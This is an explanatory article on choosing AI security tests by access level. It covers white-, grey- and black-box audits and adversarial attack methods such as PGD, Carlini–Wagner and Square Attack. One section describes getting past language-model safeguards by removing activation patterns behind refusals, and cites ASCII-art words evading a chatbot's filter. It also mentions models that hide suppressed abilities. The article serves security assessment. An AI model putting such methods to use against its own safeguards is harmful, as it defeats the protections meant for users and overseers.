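# Choosing AI security tests by what is known of the model: white-box and black-box assessment

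## What does it mean to know a model's architecture and parameters?

AI security assessment tests a machine-learning model for ways it could fail, whether through an attack or by chance. The tests available depend on how much of the model the assessor can reach. In black-box testing, an assessor can only send inputs, such as photographs, to an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) and read its answers, so they have to work by trial and error. In white-box testing, the assessor also has the file of numbers inside the classifier and can calculate which small change to a photograph will most disrupt its answer. Both terms come from software testing, and researchers adopted them when they began to attack learned models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, traces such attacks on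 spam filters to 2004 and the first effective ones on neural networks to 2013.

### A model small enough to read

Take a scorer with three inputs:

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃

A simple model might take three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. It answers "yes" when s is positive and "no" otherwise. Its architecture is the form of the calculation, which multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and compares the sum with zero. Its parameters, also called weights, are the multipliers 2, −1 and 1. For the input (1, 2, 1), the score is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the model answers "yes".

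Someone who knows only the architecture knows that the answer depends on a weighted sum, but knows almost nothing about which inputs get a "yes". Someone who also knows the parameters can work that out, and can see that x₁ counts twice as much as either of the other inputs and that x₂ counts against a "yes". In this model the weights are also the gradient, the rate at which the score s changes as each input changes slightly. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises s by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers s by 0.1.

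A neural network consists of many such scorers in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer, and this repeats through the remaining layers. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The possible answers are classes such as "cat" or "stop sign" for an image classifier, and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text for a large language model.

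A neural network's gradients differ from one input to the next because the network is nonlinear. A program has to compute them for each input by working back through the layers from the output, which requires both the parameters and the activations. A large network may have billions of parameters, so nobody can work out what it does by reading them, as they could with a simple linear scorer. White-box access gives an assessor all the parameters but not an understanding of them, so the assessor still has to test the model.

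A query is one input sent to the model and the output that comes back. How much it reveals about the model depends on the form of the output. Suppose an outsider sends (1, 2, 1) to the scorer. If the scorer returns only "yes", the outsider learns only the sign of s. If it returns a probability, calculated by the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the result is 0.731, and the outsider can invert the formula to get s = 1. In the same way, the queries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give scores of 2, −1 and 1, which are the parameters. This method works only if the outsider already knows the architecture, and a large network's parameters are harder to recover. Even so, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and details of its architecture from the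 log-probabilities it returns (the logarithms of its output probabilities).

### Levels of access, and a quarrel over grey

The usual starting point for audits is the scheme of Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Its levels are these:

- **Black-box access**: the assessor designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs.
- **Grey-box access**: the assessor also gets a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities or some activations.
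- **White-box access**: the assessor has the full model, with its parameters, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on new examples.
- **Outside-the-box access**: the assessor gets material about the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Outside-the-box access can be combined with any of the other kinds of access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the assessor run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy the parameters. This allows almost every test that white-box access does.

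A tester's level of access depends mostly on their institutional role. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy match white-box access with a company's internal teams, grey-box with trusted outside auditors, white-box or grey-box with regulators, and black-box with independent researchers and users. For the most advanced models, this overstates the access of outside auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that third parties often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had somewhat deeper access, as did two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, in pilot projects.

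Authors agree fairly well on what black-box access is, but not on what grey-box access is. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the assessor's own data as grey-box, Casper and colleagues require white-box access for it, and Brundage and colleagues place it outside the box. Brundage and colleagues are also inconsistent, because training data is white-box and samples of internal logs are grey-box in their glossary, but both training data and logs are outside the box in their table of access levels.

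*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, departs most from the other definitions. It defines grey-box access as access to a deployment's server logs, current prompts, the documents the system consults and records of its tool calls, but not to any of the base model's parameters. The paper's running example, which explains this choice, is a financial firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and documents for a planted instruction, but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data, while an outside regulator has only the inputs and outputs. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, the firm would have black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box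 material.

| | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | – | black-box | grey-box | – |
| Output probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box | – |
| Fine-tuning on the assessor's data | white-box | grey-box | outside-the-box | – |
| Training data | outside-the-box | a separate scale for information | outside-the-box | white-box |
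| Logs of the deployed system | – | – | outside-the-box | grey-box |

(A dash marks an item that the scheme does not place.) A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore provide either output probabilities or server logs, which support quite different tests. Listing exactly what the tester will receive is clumsier than using a colour label, but much harder to misread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that papers had overloaded the box terms. Instead of redefining them, it listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, the randomness used at test time, and query access with the type of output.

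### What the assessor can see and what the attacker knows

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues also use "white-box" and "black-box" to classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, knowing, for example, the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. These categories describe what a hypothetical attacker knows, not the access a real assessor has.

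An assessor and an attacker may know different amounts about the same model. Suppose a company filters email for malware. Its security team can read every parameter of the filter, so the team has white-box access, while malware senders can only send messages and watch which ones get through. To learn what those senders could achieve, the team may run a black-box test, which uses only queries, even though it still has white-box access. A reader who sees only "black-box test" in the results cannot tell whether the company denied the assessor white-box access or the assessor chose not to use it. An attacker can also know more than the assessor did, if the assessor had only query access and the model's parameters later leak.

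Testers choose how much knowledge to assume an attacker has, and security research tends to assume a lot. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works, apart from a small secret that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract through queries. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that white-box access makes audits more useful, even when the public will only have black-box access to the system.

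### How far an input may move

A test must also limit how much the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, an attacker could get a classifier to answer "dog" instead of "cat" by replacing the picture of a cat with one of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as a changed input that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of the original.

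Testers mostly use two distances, L∞ and L2. L∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose someone changes the scorer's input by (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3). The L∞ distance is 0.3 and the L2 distance is √0.27, about 0.52. The new input is (0.7, 2.3, 0.7), so the score is 1.4 − 2.3 + 0.7 = −0.2 and the answer changes to "no". If the limit is instead 0.3 in L2, the most harmful change shifts each input number in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by 0.3 × √(2² + 1² + 1²), about 0.73. The score is then 0.27 and the answer stays "yes". A claim that the scorer is "robust at ε = 0.3" therefore means nothing unless the tester names the distance.

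For images, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as a typical L∞ budget. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change each one by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 colour values, and if all of them change by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is about 12. Results under one distance do not carry over to the other. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a developer claims robustness up to 1.5 in L2, an attack that stays within 0.1 in L∞ is worth knowing about but does not disprove the claim.

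The budget is a rough substitute for what is harder to measure, whether a change is small enough to leave the right answer the same. This is tolerable for photographs but makes little sense for malware, because an attacker may rewrite as much of a program as they like provided that it still does its harm. A budget is even harder to apply to language models, because text changes in whole tokens, with no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel, and the size of a change to the text can differ greatly from the size of the change in meaning. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which keeps the word's meaning and gets past a chatbot that blocks the plain word. Rando and colleagues add that the failure no longer depends on a starting point. Calling a cat a dog is an error only if the picture still shows a cat, whereas developers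 want a chatbot never to give out harmful instructions, whatever the input. So researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, and there is no agreed ε for comparing two tests.

### Three families of test

Robustness tests, in the narrow sense, apply random or natural changes and count the failures. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard set of such tests for image classifiers, using corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, and deliberately excluded worst-case changes. Adversarial tests search for the worst change within the allowed budget. Verification proves that no change within the budget can cause a failure. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) noted that "adversarial robustness" had often become interchangeable with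 "robustness" in the literature.

The families of tests give very different results on the scorer. At the same starting point, (1, 2, 1), with an L∞ budget of 0.3, a robustness test that adds random noise, drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3 for each input, turns the answer to "no" about once in 324 tries. A tester who runs a hundred tries will probably report a pass. An adversarial test that uses the parameters needs only one try. It lowers x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative weight, and the score drops to −0.2.

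The gap between the worst change and a random one widens as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a scorer has n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst change within an L∞ budget of ε shifts the score by εmn, because the changes to the inputs all move the score in the same direction. The effects of random changes mostly cancel. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 1 and ε = 0.01, the worst change shifts the score by 100, while random changes of 0.01 up or down typically shift it by about 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the worst change on a model with the scorer's architecture and many more inputs, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images changed with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people can still read the changed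 images easily. They also changed a deep network's classification of a photograph with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Passing a random test is weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker or avoid rare accidents. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion; a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Natural corruptions should still be tested separately, since they happen every day without an attacker. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) accordingly ranks image classifiers separately on L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions. An adversarial test can prove with one success that a fault exists, but it can't prove that there are none.

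Verification can remove that doubt for a given input and distance. If no input value changes by more than ε, the score at (1, 2, 1) can fall by at most 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε, so it never drops below 1 − 4ε. For every ε under 0.25 the score stays positive, and the answer stays "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. The 0.25 is a certificate, a proven radius within which the output cannot change, and it holds only for this input and this distance. For the scorer, the proof took one line of arithmetic on the parameters. That arithmetic no longer works in a network with nonlinear functions between its layers, and Vassilev and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the chief limit on formal methods.

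## Which adversarial tests need the model's parameters?

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the search for the worst change within a budget as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every change δ in S

Here x is the original input, y is its right answer, θ is the model's parameters and S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those within ε in L∞. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier it is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With two possible answers, a loss above 0.69 means the model's answer is wrong, because p is below one half.

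A tester gets the gradient of the loss from a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. One pair of passes gives the slope of the loss for every input number. The tester needs only these gradients, not the parameters, so a developer could run the backward passes and share only the results. The main white-box attacks differ in how they use the gradients.

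### One step with the whole budget

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input number by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only its pluses and minuses.

The small scorer from earlier, s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, gives the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) a score of 0.8. The probability of "yes" is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss is (−0.62, 0.31, −0.31), so the attack lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂. With ε = 0.25, the new input is (0.25, 0.55, −0.15). The score drops to −0.2, the loss rises to 0.80 and the answer changes to "no".

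As before, each unit of budget lowers the score by 4, so the smallest budget that can flip the answer is 0.8/4 = 0.2 if the inputs can take any value. If they were brightness values, which cannot go below zero, x₃ could fall by only 0.1, and the smallest budget would rise to 0.7/3, about 0.233. A test of an image classifier therefore has to keep inputs within their valid range as well as within the budget.

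For a linear scorer, the method finds the worst change exactly. For a network, the slopes are accurate only near the starting point, so one long step only approximates the worst change. That approximation is often enough to fool the network. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a deep network on 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a network is robust than a successful one is that it is vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from this one-step attack and found that, for large budgets, the networks learned to resist it but not an attack that took several steps.

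### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The tester usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every input number by α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss at the current point. The projection, written Π, then returns any number that is more than ε from its original value to that limit. (The method increases the loss; "descent" in its name refers to decreasing the negative of the loss.) On the scorer, with ε = 0.25, α = 0.1 and the original input as the start, the first step lowers the score to 0.4 and the second to 0. The third would change each number by a total of 0.3, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.25 and the score ends at −0.2. A single step of size ε would give the same score, because a linear scorer has the same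 slopes everywhere.

Extra steps make an attack on a neural network considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their most resistant classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The classifier correctly labelled 87.3% of unchanged images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

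A run can also get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so testers restart from other random points and keep the worst result for the network. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100 steps.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with similar final losses and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated peaks of higher loss might exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) put that model through a broader test, and its accuracy fell only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD had given badly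 misleading results for many other models, which Croce and Hein blamed on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### Auto-PGD: fewer settings to get wrong

Croce and Hein's remedy for the step size is Auto-PGD, which leaves the tester only the number of steps to choose. Each step mixes a PGD step with some of the previous movement:

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

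The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, the program reviews progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the last review left η unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. This makes the search cover the allowed set broadly at first and narrow later.

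The trouble with cross-entropy lies in the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 1,000, 600 and 200, and the first class is right. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the probability of that class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient comes out as zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing a single answer. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where gradients become useless to an attack although the model stays easy to fool. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of logits:

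−(logit of the right class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the three logits above the ratio is −400/800 = −0.5, and multiplying or dividing them all by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

Changing the loss strengthens the attack more than setting the step size automatically. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy with cross-entropy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the ratio loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The gap between losses can be much larger for a single model. One defended CIFAR-10 model had 81.30% accuracy on unchanged images and 79.67% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 44.50% against Auto-PGD with the ratio loss and five restarts. An assessor who ran only the first attack would have reported that the defence was almost perfect.

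### Attacks that look for the smallest change

With a fixed budget, a tester learns whether the model fails within ε. Other attacks estimate how far away the nearest failure lies. For a linear scorer the answer is a formula, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on it. In L2 the shortest change that reaches the boundary between two answers is

r = −(s / ‖w‖²) · w

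where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) this gives (−0.267, 0.133, −0.133), a distance of 0.8/√6, or about 0.33. The L∞ version divides the score by the sum of the weights without their signs, and so gives 0.8/4 = 0.2 again. For a network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, makes the corresponding change, recalculates and repeats until the answer flips. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure of crossing the boundary.

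Using DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found far smaller adversarial changes than the fast gradient sign method did. On one MNIST network, the fast gradient sign method needed changes five times as large in L2. The L2 comparison favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method limits its changes in L∞, but even in L∞ its changes were 2.6 times as large. However, DeepFool moves greedily toward the boundary that appears nearest at each step, and it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

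Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search more patiently. To push an image into a chosen wrong class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second stays positive until the model outputs t. The constant c sets the balance between them. For the scorer, with "no" as the target, f equals the score while the score is positive. If c = 0.1, the best compromise moves the input by 0.12 and leaves the score at 0.5, so the attack fails. The compromise reaches the boundary only when c ≈ 0.27, at the distance of 0.33 that DeepFool also gives. On a network, if c is too large, the search gives too much weight to reaching the target class and misses closer examples. Carlini and Wagner therefore use repeated bisection to look for the smallest c that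 works. They also write each pixel as a function that cannot leave the valid range, so they don't need the projection.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, the function an attack minimises to make a network misclassify an image. The worst version, cross-entropy, produced changes to the image about three times as large as the best did, although earlier papers had suggested it most often. Their main target was defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

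The attacks differ enormously in cost. The passes below are for one image, with the settings from the published experiments.

| Attack | Forward-and-backward passes | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | whether one particular change fools the model |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 20 | the worst change found within ε |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | the same, after a wider search |
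| Auto-PGD, one run | 100 | the same, with no step size to choose |
| DeepFool, ten classes | usually under 3 rounds, each with one forward and ten backward passes | a quick upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 values of c | 200,000 per target class | a tighter upper limit, at a high price |

Carlini and Wagner's total of 200,000 steps could usually be reduced with little loss, because they ran 10,000 steps at each value of c and 1,000 usually came within 5% of the best result. For a tester with 10,000 images, Auto-PGD is still far more practical than a full Carlini–Wagner search. These attacks cannot give a lower limit on the distance to the nearest failure, however much computation they use. If an attack finds a failure at a distance of 0.33, the nearest one is at 0.33 or closer.

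### Where the scores stand

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and on which the attack finds no damaging change within the budget. The usual public record is RobustBench, which scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of Auto-PGD and other attacks, and treats attacks designed for a particular model as a complement to it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the results for all 186 of its adversarially trained models, that is, models that had learned from adversarial examples during training. The leaders in July 2026 were these:

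| Benchmark | Budget | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In early 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested under the same L∞ budget scored 59.53%, and the one ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 scored 27.6%. Scores on this leaderboard have risen a lot since then but have stopped rising, and its newest model dates from 2024. An attacker who can change each colour value by about 3% still defeats the top CIFAR-10 model on roughly a quarter of the images.

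Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. The ImageNet leader classifies 78.80% of them correctly, while the best classifier without adversarial training reaches 91.00%. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average.

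Plain PGD can give higher accuracy scores than AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. The best, Swin-L, had 63.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The weakest, ResNet-101, had 46.5% and 42.2%. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 1.5 points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point between two models is not meaningful.

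A high score also does not mean that a classifier categorizes pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which split a pair of robust classifiers drawn from a set of four, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to split it from another. The average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched one classifier and not the other. Testing 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures gave a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures lie farther from existing photographs than any ε allows, so an attack limited by ε would never find them.

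### Counting active units

White-box access also lets testers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. Finer versions divide each unit's usual range of activations into sections and count how many the tests reach, or look for values outside that range. The tester needs the activations but not the gradients. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from a European standards body, includes neuron coverage and several variants among its criteria for judging whether testing has gone far enough, and says testers can use such criteria to decide when to stop.

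Coverage can badly mislead a tester who uses it to decide when to stop. The small scorer has only one unit, so with a threshold of zero, the single input (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) activates it and brings coverage to 100%, although a change of 0.2 would flip the answer. The input that exposes the fault, (0.25, 0.55, −0.15), gives a negative score and adds nothing to coverage, so a tester trying only to raise coverage has no reason to include it.

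Larger networks show the same problem. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing adversarial attacks to also favour inputs that raised neuron coverage. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images and produced a less even mix of predictions. High coverage is therefore a poor reason to end a security test, though low coverage may still help identify units that no test has exercised.

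### What parameters allow on language models

Gradients are easy to compute on a language model, but a tester can't follow them in small steps as on an image. The model turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and a backward pass gives the slope for each number. Slightly shifting those numbers, however, usually produces a list that matches no real token. The tester therefore uses the gradient to rank possible replacement tokens by their predicted effect, then runs the model to check the most promising ones. The prediction assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way from one token to another, and often they do not. A failed token search is thus weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run on an image, where the steps can be as short as the tester likes.

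A tester with access to a model's activations can change them directly instead of through a prompt. While the model is running, the tester adds a pattern of numbers to the activations of one layer, or removes one, and the later layers process the result. If the model stops refusing harmful requests when a certain pattern is removed, its refusals depended on that pattern, even if nobody has found a prompt that gets past them. This does not prove that a user could cause the same failure with a prompt, because many sets of activations cannot be produced by any text. However, a model that withstood every change to a layer's activations up to a given size would also withstand any prompt that changed them by no more than that. The tester has to state the size, as with ε for images, because a large enough change can make a model produce almost anything.

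Testers can retrain a model to check whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. Developers may train a model to refuse dangerous tasks or do them badly, but the model can keep the underlying ability. The tester fine-tunes the model briefly on a small number of examples and measures its performance again. A sharp improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, but the examples might also have taught it something new. The tester can check this by giving the same training to a comparable model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the improvement came from the training. The tester can do all this without seeing the parameters if the developer offers fine-tuning through an interface, as in the grey-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

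Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can attack the model by editing its activations or retraining it. An assessor who tests only prompts misses these attacks.

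## What can be tested with queries alone?

A tester without the parameters cannot run a backward pass, so PGD and other gradient attacks will not work in their usual form. The tester can instead estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, search for a harmful change to the input by trial and error, or attack a similar model and reuse the inputs that fool it. A model that returns only its top answer takes many more queries to attack than one that gives a probability for every class. Attack papers usually call even the second kind "black-box", though Casper and colleagues would count it as grey-box access.

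### Estimating the gradient from scores

To measure the slope for one input number, the tester queries the model with that number raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the small scorer returns 1.0 for x₁ = 0.6 and 0.6 for x₁ = 0.4, so the slope is (1.0 − 0.6)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 2. Two queries each for x₂ and x₃ give slopes of −1 and 1. After six queries the tester has the whole gradient and can run the fast gradient sign method as if the parameters were public.

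The number of queries grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so one estimate takes 301,056 queries, and a PGD run of 20 steps would take about six million. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a slightly larger image, which would need 536,406 queries per estimate. At each step, they measured only 128 randomly chosen slopes and changed only the corresponding input numbers. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which cut the numbers to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072.

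With these savings, an attack of 1,500 steps still used up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes per image. It fooled Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 88.9% of 150 images. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on all of them, with changes about a third as large. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. Chen and colleagues tested this on one image of a bagel, chosen because the shorter attack had failed on it. The model first classified it as a grand piano after 15,227 steps, or nearly 3.9 million queries.

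The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs only two queries per estimate, however many inputs there are. It shifts every input at once, each up or down at random, and then reverses all the shifts. If a tester moves the scorer's x₁ and x₃ up by 0.1 and x₂ down by 0.1, and then does the opposite, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The slope along that direction is 4, so SPSA estimates the gradient as (4, −4, 4), which has the right signs but the wrong sizes. If all three inputs had moved together, the estimate would have been (2, 2, 2), with the wrong sign for x₂. The estimates give the true gradient, (2, −1, 1), only when averaged over all possible directions.

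On an image, a single SPSA estimate is therefore mostly noise, and the tester has to average many of them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used batches of 8,192 directions for 40 steps. At two queries per direction, that is about 655,000 queries per image. The attack left a robust classifier with 64.9% accuracy, while PGD with true gradients reduced it to 61.1%. A tester with only queries would have overstated the model's robustness by almost four points, after far more computation.

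### Searching by trial and error

A tester can also do without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes a random change to the image and keeps it only if it narrows the right class's lead over the others. For an L∞ budget of ε, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering their colour values by the full ε. For each later change, it picks a square at a random position and resets each colour inside it to ε above or below the original. The squares start at 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. Each attempt takes one query.

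The shape matters because the first layer of most image classifiers slides small square filters across the picture. A square patch completely covers more filter positions than the same number of scattered pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels and chose their signs independently, the attack needed 401 queries on average to fool ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, compared with 73 when they used squares and one sign per colour.

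Square Attack, limited to 10,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on practically none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average. For VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough. These three models had no adversarial training, and robust models take many more queries to attack. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries, a million queries per image, to bring accuracy down to 88.25%. Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, as *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes, so the RobustBench scores given earlier already include a query-based attack.

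If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an input have no visible effect, because the label changes only at the boundary between two answers. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original image. At each step it tries a random move that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small move towards it, and keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong.

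On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving. The changes it found were smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's and slightly larger than DeepFool's, although both use gradients. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial classifiers that recognised brands and celebrities, using only the top label. Most of these attacks succeeded only with larger changes, some of which were slightly noticeable.

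Later label-only attacks make better use of each query. If a tester moves the scorer's input from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) in the worst direction, lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂, the answer flips once each number has moved by 0.2. Repeated halving can locate that point to within 0.001 in ten queries. The attack then looks for directions in which the boundary is nearer. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe how to compare two directions with a single extra query. The tester moves the input the same distance in the new direction, and if the model is still wrong, the boundary is nearer that way.

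Black-box attacks need far fewer queries than they did in 2017. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed significantly fewer than earlier label-only attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues (2025) reported that recent black-box attacks typically need under 1,000. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks using scores need dozens of queries, while the best using only labels need thousands. Some of the drop comes from a change of goal. The Boundary Attack kept running to find the smallest change to the input it could, though Brendel and colleagues noted that the change became too small to notice much earlier in the run. Newer attacks often stop as soon as the change is within a fixed limit, ε.

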